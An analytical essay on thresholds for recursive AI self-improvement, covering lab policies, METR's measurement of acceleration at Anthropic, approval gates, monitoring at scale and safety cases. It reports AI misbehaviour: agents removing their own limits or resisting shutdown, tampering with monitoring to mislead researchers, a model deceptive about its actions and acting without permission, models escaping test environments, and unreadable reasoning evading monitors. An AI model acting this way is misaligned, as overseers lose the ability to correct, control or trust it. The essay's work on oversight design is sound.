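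The researchers call the compute limit for Threshold Two "little compute", but it allows a hundred times as much as a frontier training run. That is more than any thief or small group could get, and perhaps more than any company has. A system could therefore cross the threshold even if nobody yet had enough compute to use it that way. The bigger problem is testing. A company can test Threshold One by switching the agents off and seeing what happens. Threshold Two is about what agents could do, and nobody should test that by letting them try, so any judgment that a system has crossed it will always be a forecast.

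### Weak and strong recursion

Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks most of this debate puts the line in the wrong place. He would prohibit only strong recursion, in which a technology plans and develops its successor alone. He argues that handing AI control of its successors with little practical human oversight is a bad idea, no matter how useful it might be, and he supports laws against it worldwide.

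He sees weak recursion, in which AI is one of the inputs to better AI, as the normal way technology develops. He also thinks money limits it, so that it moves roughly as fast as investors fund it. Even if training compute didn't drive Anthropic's recent acceleration, the engineering, experiment design and analysis also run on computers, and the leading companies have greatly expanded the compute they use to run models.

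A ban would also block useful work. An AI system better at designing chemicals might help with new materials as well as poisons, and every frontier developer's safety plan depends on AI to monitor agents and do safety research. Ball does want rules for weak recursion, and has supported embedded evaluators, published reports of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits.

Public evidence fits his description of the current situation. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic also seems to agree with him about strong recursion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and it is considering a policy change to preserve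 human control.

Weak recursion can also advance capabilities faster than safeguards can keep up. Ball himself says it could make capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than they ever have. If a model suddenly becomes able to break into power grids, a government has the same few months to react whether agents planned the model alone or people approved every step. Threshold Two accounts for this because agents can cross it even with a handful of people helping.

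Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also speaks only for himself, would act on that worry now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks developers should probably slow down until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. He isn't responding to Ball, but a rule against only strong recursion wouldn't yet cause the slowdown he wants.

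Fist, Khan and colleagues take an intermediate position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose that if pacing AI development becomes necessary, governments should specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments do it badly.

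Ball's argument against a ban is the stronger one, because a rule against using AI to improve AI would cover the tuning program and probably spelling correction in a researcher's emails. But his list of duties for weak recursion suggests that weak recursion also needs a threshold, to set when those duties must be in force. His line is also less sharp than it sounds. A company might go from reading all the code its agents write, to reading a sample, to signing a summary. Each change is small, and people are formally in charge throughout. Ball wants them to be in charge "in actual fact", so applying his line requires a way to tell actual control from formal control.

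### The four cases

The table gives the most natural answer for each definition. In the last column, the agent runs on a model that is already public and does ordinary work, such as customer support.

| Definition | Automatic tuning | 80% of code, reviewed | Weekly summary | Agent that renews its servers and edits its instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Human involvement** | | | | |
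| IDAIS red line | No | No | Probably: nobody assists, and approval is thin | Yes, if its edits count as improvement |
| Ball's strong recursion | No | No | Disputed | No: it makes no successor |
| Institute for Security and Technology definition (a self-improving loop, with or without people) | No | Partly | Probably | Only if instructions count as code and the gains build on each other |
| **Reliance on AI** | | | | |
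| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| OpenAI, High | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | No | Only if agents could replace any team at similar cost | No |
| **Speed** | | | | |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Only at 5 times the 2024 pace, for months | The same, or if the agents are superhuman researchers | No |
| Anthropic | No | Only if AI doubles the pace | Only if AI doubles the pace | No |
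| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No | Only if progress is substantially faster | Only if progress is substantially faster | No |
| **Reachable harm** | | | | |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | No | Only if a catastrophe is within reach | Only if a catastrophe is within reach | No |

All ten definitions rightly exclude automatic tuning, since developers would otherwise have met them years ago. The definitions often classify the two companies the same way, although a person reviews all the code at one and reads little more than a weekly summary at the other. Anthropic's speed threshold can't distinguish them if they progress at the same pace, because both would fall below it at 1.5 times the old pace and above it at 2.5 times if AI caused the increase.

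A speed-based threshold compares today's rate of AI progress with an earlier rate, so it cannot detect the self-renewing agent, which trains no models and does no research. The ratio would not change even if the agent started ten thousand copies of itself, spent the company's whole budget on servers and deleted the instruction to stop when asked. The thresholds for reliance and harm also miss the agent, because they were written with research labs and catastrophes in mind. Strong recursion fails as a threshold too, since an agent can take over its own operation without designing a successor.

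OpenAI's framework also comes close with a research category called "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation". It covers models that can survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown, get resources to keep themselves going and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and hasn't set levels for the category. An agent that pays its server bills and breaks no laws could do most of the other things listed and still fall outside it. The Beijing scientists' separate red line against AI systems that "unduly" increase their power might apply, depending on what counts as an undue increase for a customer support agent.

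A sensible line for self-management would be whether a system can change the limits that people have placed on it. Since the late 2000s, cloud companies have offered autoscaling software, which starts extra servers without asking anyone. This software would stay below the line because a person sets its rule and its maximum, and it can't change either. An agent that rewrites its greetings but can't change its budget would also stay below the line. An agent that can edit its own instructions would cross it if those instructions include a limit, such as a maximum of forty copies, because the agent could remove that limit.

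Minimum safeguards need at least two thresholds, one for control over a system's limits and one for how quickly dangerous abilities are arriving. A company could keep humans in control of every limit and still improve its models five times as fast as before, with governments months behind. The control threshold would also have to apply more widely than company policies do now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their policies for their own models and research, and an airline that lets its support agent rent servers has probably never written one.

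## How to tell that the line has been crossed

A company can check the control threshold fairly directly. For each limit on an agent, such as its budget or its number of copies, staff find out which accounts can change the limit, then have the agent try to change it on a test system. The threshold for how quickly dangerous abilities are arriving is much harder to check. Developers and evaluators mostly ask how much AI speeds up AI research, and they look at the share of code that AI writes, the share of research it leads, what staff report, the length of the tasks it completes, and how fast benchmark scores rise.

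### Code, research and surveys

The easiest method is to count the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's figure, over 80% in May 2026, describes how its engineers work but doesn't measure the pace of progress. If writing code takes up a third of the time between one model and the next, making it instantaneous would raise the company's pace to only 1.5 times what it was, because the other two-thirds would still take as long as before. The share also can't rise above 100%, while the speed-up could keep growing for years.

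Anthropic's automation index comes closer to showing who is in charge. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't show which quarter of the work Claude leads, and if it is the routine quarter, people may still do nearly everything that sets the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, six months of data are consistent with many growth curves, including some that flatten well before that point.

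On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also sells the product it measured. People still direct the system and set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

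People are surprisingly bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so surveys can mislead even when they ask the people who should know best. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. According to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about AI today. It is still a reason to doubt self-reports, since the programmers got even the direction wrong.

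The Anthropic staff who reported a twelvefold productivity gain in polls may be making a similar mistake. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. Even if the answers are right, the company as a whole could speed up much less. If AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so the work gets done about 1.85 times as fast.

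A system card is the document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's own surveys found a productivity gain of about fourfold, but that the company warned progress hadn't accelerated by nearly as much. Early claims of big wins from AI also hadn't held up when somebody checked.

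### Task length and benchmark scores

Tests of the models avoid the problem of self-reports. METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale by timing people on them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set, which ranged from 66 single-step tasks, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems that allow eight hours.

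The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate METR chooses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure would matter much more to a manager deciding whether to leave agents unsupervised.

The trend in task length can also speed up without AI doing research. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises on graded tasks) accounts for a sizeable fraction of compute spending. If that's right, much of the speed-up came from a one-time shift of money into a newer kind of training.

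Anthropic tracks benchmark scores with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the Mythos Preview card calls an "internal fork." To measure acceleration, an evaluator plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9.

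This takes time to work. Suppose a company's models gain a point a month, the pace doubles, and individual scores scatter by about 3 points in either direction. After one month the new trend is only a point ahead of the old one, too little to distinguish from noise. After six months it is six points ahead and fairly obvious, but by then the company has made a year's progress at the old pace. The full delay is longer, because the research behind a model is done before the model is scored.

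### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to combine these measures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, spending on agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also conducted about 15 interviews that excluded the most sensitive topics, and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies have given it access and usage credits.

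METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace (interval 1.5 to 2.8) covers only the index scores. When asked for a broader judgment, most METR staff on the project said they think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR says its estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave earlier, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer models. The unreleased models also bear on the objection that Mythos was a one-off jump from a larger training run. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos with no other change in the trend, but thinks the internal models rule this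 out. That is a decent reply, though it depends on models that nobody outside can test.

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one (1 plus a fifth of the 0.9 increase). METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. AI helps Anthropic's researchers more than it replaces them. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a bigger role.

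METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It might be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, because further automation could speed up progress more, and because the index has sometimes understated models' real-world effect. METR also isn't confident in its finding about bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times during the project.

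Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for this result, and even METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The result is somewhat more credible because METR didn't expect it. Its staff had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since diminishing returns should slow a company down unless it keeps adding a lot more of some input. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

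The evidence for some acceleration looks good, since even METR's low figure is 1.3 times the earlier pace. It is less clear whether the pace has doubled, which is Anthropic's threshold, because a factor of 2 falls in the middle of the uncertainty range.

### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which nobody claims Anthropic has. The other, which Zinner describes in detail, is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even more acceleration.

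This threshold is looser than the phrase "attributable to AI" suggests. A company at 2.2 times its old pace could meet it even if AI alone had raised the pace to only 1.6 times. METR's 80% would easily count as a substantial part, so the dispute is mostly about whether the pace has doubled.

For most of 2026, Anthropic said the line had not been crossed. METR thought the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

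The August risk report is the most awkward case, because it had a public and a private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

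METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. "Less than 2" was therefore a defensible answer, but somebody who read only the public version would have thought the margin was larger than it was.

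Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and had to describe its risks to investors. The order of its statements was:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | Below a factor of 2 | Brinsa |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards | Zinner |
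| 2 November | First amendment | Had missed one before; "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Has met it | Zinner |

Anthropic based the final determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling for it to apply. In the same amendment, Anthropic removed a statement that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that, in her reading, the threshold looked crossed.

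Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that sceptics suspect this kind of disclosure is partly marketing. They have a point, because a company that warns investors about a product good enough to build its successor is also advertising the product. However, METR had no shares to sell and came to a similar view of the pace. Anthropic's forecast is weaker, because the company hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

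The policy's current requirements for Anthropic are more plans than prohibitions. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and internal testing that finds more holes in its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. It is to describe its progress in risk reports, with outside review. The policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

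The plans Zinner describes do not include a pause in training. Two days after the determination, he had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports. McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety and security measures.

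### Early and late signs

Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Lagging indicators, such as benchmark trends, change after the thing they measure. Leading indicators change beforehand, which gives people time to act, but somebody has to judge what they imply.

Tests of research ability are a typical leading indicator. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users, outside testers gave it a machine-learning task with unpublished results. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was overconfident and poor at judging which ideas were good. A result like this clearly shows that models are getting better at research, but no formula converts it into a rate of progress.

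OpenAI's Critical level uses one leading and one lagging indicator, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises both. The post argues that the lagging indicator, a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, comes far too late. It also points out that the leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no benchmark or test attached to it. Two people could disagree about whether the same agent qualifies, and the framework gives them no way to settle it.

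The post's best objection is that OpenAI decides for itself. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside groups helped evaluate biological risk, cyberattack and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and itself judges that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase.

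An outside evaluator wouldn't fix the vague definitions. METR spent months at Anthropic and ended with a range that includes both sides of the line. But it did catch the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording, which the company had no obvious reason to point out.

### A loop that nobody notices

All of this assumes that a self-reinforcing loop would show up as faster progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that it might not. His test is a ratio:

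R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1. This condition is similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived from economics, but Burtsev also follows what happens over time.

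One of his scenarios makes the point well. Capability *x* starts at 0 and can't go above 1, the limit of what current methods can achieve. He sets *a* = 3 and σ = 2/(1 − *x*), so research gets harder as the limit approaches, and χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI becomes more useful. A gain takes half a year to feed back into research. At the start, R = 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. Working through his equations gives the following:

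| Capability *x* | χ | R | Pace of progress, compared with the start | Pace without feedback from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 93% | 79% |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 94% | 49% |

R stays above 1 while *x* rises from 0.11 to 0.30, which takes nearly five years. Progress during that time is slightly *slower* than at the start, so anyone watching a chart of capability would see an almost straight line and conclude that nothing had happened. But the feedback is cancelling out the growing difficulty of research. Without it, progress would have slowed to about half its original pace by the end of the period. In the long run, the feedback brings AI to *x* = 0.5, which Burtsev uses as a stand-in for human-level AI, much sooner, after about 13 years instead of 24.

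Conversely, in his basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more researchers speeds up without changing R. METR's figure of 1.9, even if accurate, therefore can't show whether R is above or below 1 at Anthropic. For the same reason, the comparison with a world without AI matters more than the comparison with last year. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

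Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. Nobody has direct estimates of *a* or of how quickly research is getting harder, so no company can calculate its R today. To calculate it, a developer would have to measure how much each improvement in its models speeds up work on the next one, how much of that gain survives to release, and how much more effort each new advance takes. Some of the data METR saw at Anthropic, such as the history of algorithmic efficiency and which staff contributed to which advances, would be a start.

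Even then, studying one company might miss the loop. Burtsev shows that several developers can each have a ratio below 1 while the group's ratio is above 1, because they learn from each other's advances. Suppose two equal companies each have an internal ratio of 0.7, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined ratio is 1.1. An evaluator who measured only the internal loop at either company would find 0.7 and report that its gains were shrinking.

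## Human approval of what the machines build

A rule that people must approve certain steps is appealing largely because it applies even if evaluators cannot tell whether a company's AI research has become self-reinforcing. The Beijing scientists made human approval part of their red line in 2024, but Clymer and colleagues observed a year later that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". At a minimum, the approver must understand the request and be able to refuse it, and the refusal must take effect.

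### Inside an approval gate

An approval gate consists of a request, an approver, the evidence the approver sees, and the consequence of a refusal. For a training run, the request might give the purpose, the data, the number of chips and the results that would make staff stop early. If the request is only "continue training", nobody can check later whether the company did what the approver agreed to.

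Companies differ on who decides. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, while Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, but top management could reject the recommendations, so the people assessing the risk could advise against a release but not block it.

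Refusing to release an AI model can leave some of its risks in place. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hopes to train the same base model further. The cancellation kept the model from customers, but its weights still exist and need protecting.

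Refusing a training run before it starts achieves more than refusing later, because the run then produces no weights. OpenAI did something like this in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run while it used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave as intended.

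### Which decisions people should keep

The case for requiring human approval every time is strongest for three of the seven decisions in the development pipeline: starting a large training run, changing the monitoring, and releasing a new model inside the company.

Large training runs are expensive and fairly rare, so requiring approval for each one adds little work. They also produce the models that somebody could steal or misuse. Clymer and colleagues give unauthorised training runs as a leading example of agents misusing compute, but a run can be unauthorised only if somebody was supposed to authorise it. Small experiments don't need individual approval, but somebody has to track their combined size, because a hundred small runs could amount to one large one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem with models' actions, where each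 step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

Even small changes to monitoring need human approval, because people rely on monitoring when they approve everything else. Lermen describes a scenario in which AI agents tamper with the monitoring so that researchers see slower progress in capabilities and faster progress in safety than there really is. The researchers could then make wrong decisions even if they followed every approval rule.

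An internal release gives a new model access to the company's code, servers and other models. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes tested models only before public release, so the company's own approval was the only check on internal release. OpenAI's tests of the long-running model missed several kinds of bad behaviour that appeared once staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but the post doesn't make clear when it must.

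The other four decisions can involve people less often. Nobody can approve every line of code. A person can set a ceiling on compute instead of approving each renewal. AI systems can grade ordinary performance tests, but Clymer and colleagues would keep people in charge of judging safety evidence unless the company has compelling reasons to trust the AI that judges it.

Choosing the research problem is harder to classify. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that people at Anthropic still do this largely because Claude lacks "research taste", the judgment to tell which problems are worth solving. That reason will disappear if models get better at choosing problems. A company that wants people to keep setting the direction after that will need a rule that requires it.

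Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely leave Claude to build its own successors. It has said that it will consider requiring human approval for some research decisions, but it hasn't yet committed to a rule. A rule's value would depend on which decisions it covered. Requiring approval only for research topics, for example, wouldn't help much if agents could still rewrite the alarms on their own.

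### The manager with the summary

Meaningful approval requires understanding, time, independence and the power to refuse. Recent events at OpenAI show why understanding alone isn't enough. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

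David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he left, was also short of time. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he complained the company "springs from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants the layers of redundancy and slow planning that nuclear plants and busy airports have.

Reviewers' independence is harder to judge from outside. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't verify why the researchers were dismissed, but reviewers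 who merely suspect they could be fired for refusing approval will probably refuse less often.

The manager who signs a one-page summary each Friday, after agents have chosen and run experiments all week, does badly on all four conditions. If a hundred agents each produce a million tokens a day, they produce 500 million in five days. A page holds about 500, so the manager reads one token for every million produced, and the agents choose what goes on the page. The experiments are already over, so a refusal can affect only the following week. If the manager's bonus depends on the release date, the manager has a reason not to look too closely. And if the agents continue by default on Monday, withholding the signature doesn't stop them.

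This can be fixed without the manager reading 500 million tokens. The agents could submit their plan on Monday, before using the chips. Someone from another team could list its possible flaws. The chips could stay locked until the manager signs, so doing nothing counts as a refusal. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes about government review of new models, but her objection to reviewing a model "without consequence" applies equally to the Friday signature.

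### More than anyone can read

Those changes help with a few big decisions, but they don't show the manager whether the agents are doing something harmful in between. Somebody has to look at the agents' work to find that out.

*Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If each agent produces a million tokens a day, together they produce 30 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or roughly 120,000 tokens if a token counts as a word. Reading each day's output would take 250,000 full-time reviewers, far more people than Anthropic employs.

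The figure of a million tokens is an assumption and may be too low. An agent in continuous use would produce that many in about 17 minutes at the speed Lermen assumes, 1,000 tokens a second. Even if the output were a tenth of what is assumed, the company would need 25,000 people to read it.

Reviewers could check a random sample instead. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of actions, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* checked actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance requires *n* to be about 3/*p*. Suppose each action is 400 tokens long. A reviewer can then check 300 actions a day, and the 30,000 agents together take 75 million.

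| The fault occurs once in | Cases per day | Actions to check for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviewer-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 actions | 75,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 actions | 750 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million actions | 7.5 | 30 million | 100,000 |

The workload in the middle row is manageable. Fifty reviewers could finish it in 20 working days, though the fault would keep happening 750 times a day while they read. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise the fault on sight. If they miss half of the cases, they have to check twice as many actions.

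Sampling is much better at catching repeated behavior than single acts. If an agent corrupts one training data file, a sample of 300,000 of that day's 75 million actions has a 0.4% chance of including that act. Reviewers can improve the odds by focusing on the most important actions, such as edits to training data or monitoring code, but then a person or system has to pick those out of the 75 million.

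In practice the overseer will be another AI system, and Lermen's paper centres on this dilemma. People can stay informed only if AI compresses the work of AI before they see it. He estimates that growth in computing power alone would raise the compression that 1,000 full-time readers need from about ten thousand times to about a million times by 2030. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, but the people at the top then depend on every monitor below them. Safety research is still trying to produce a trustworthy AI overseer, so a developer can't assume it has one.

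AI reviewers help. HotHardware reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, and that in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Good engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would also have missed two-thirds of them, and a test on past bugs may not show how well it would catch an agent that was hiding something.

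An overseer can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This often reveals more than the answer does, but it doesn't always show the model's real reasoning. Lermen notes that researchers are developing models that reason in numbers people can't read, and that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such a method on its own. The change would look like routine engineering, but it should be treated as a change to the monitoring and require a person's approval.

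Clymer and colleagues' rule against leaving safety evidence to AI is unworkable in its strictest form, because there is too much work for people to check. The most workable version is probably to have people check the AI that summarises the work rather than all the work itself. They can compare a sample of summaries with the original logs, and plant faults to see how many the summaries report. Planted faults only test how well the system catches problems that somebody has already imagined. This is a serious limitation, but a company that plants faults still learns more about what its system misses than one that never has.

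### Safety cases

Even with a good summary, the person approving a system needs a way to judge how much evidence is enough. Several industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Britain, even blocks of flats above 18 metres or seven storeys need one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss how to apply the method, long used in safety-critical industries, to frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

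A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in particular conditions. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designers have to answer for things they can't control. For an AI training run, the boundary presumably has to include the model, the monitoring and the isolated computers used for the run.

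Next come the argument and the evidence. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, an outside group, to assess four claims that complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

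Four claims together make a reasonable argument that no subversion has occurred. Training records would need to show that nothing in training encouraged it, test results and logs that none appeared in tests or in use, and experiments on the monitors that they would have detected it. A challenger should focus on the monitors, because if they can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, clean tests and logs prove much less.

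The challenge matters because a safety case can easily become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though that type of aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Emily Harbottle, an army helicopter pilot at the time, recalls in *Building safety and risk* that safety in military aviation had been "pretty much a paper-work exercise".

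On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

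The most useful part of the proposal is its decision procedure, which Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on that case. Performance reviews also take safety into account.

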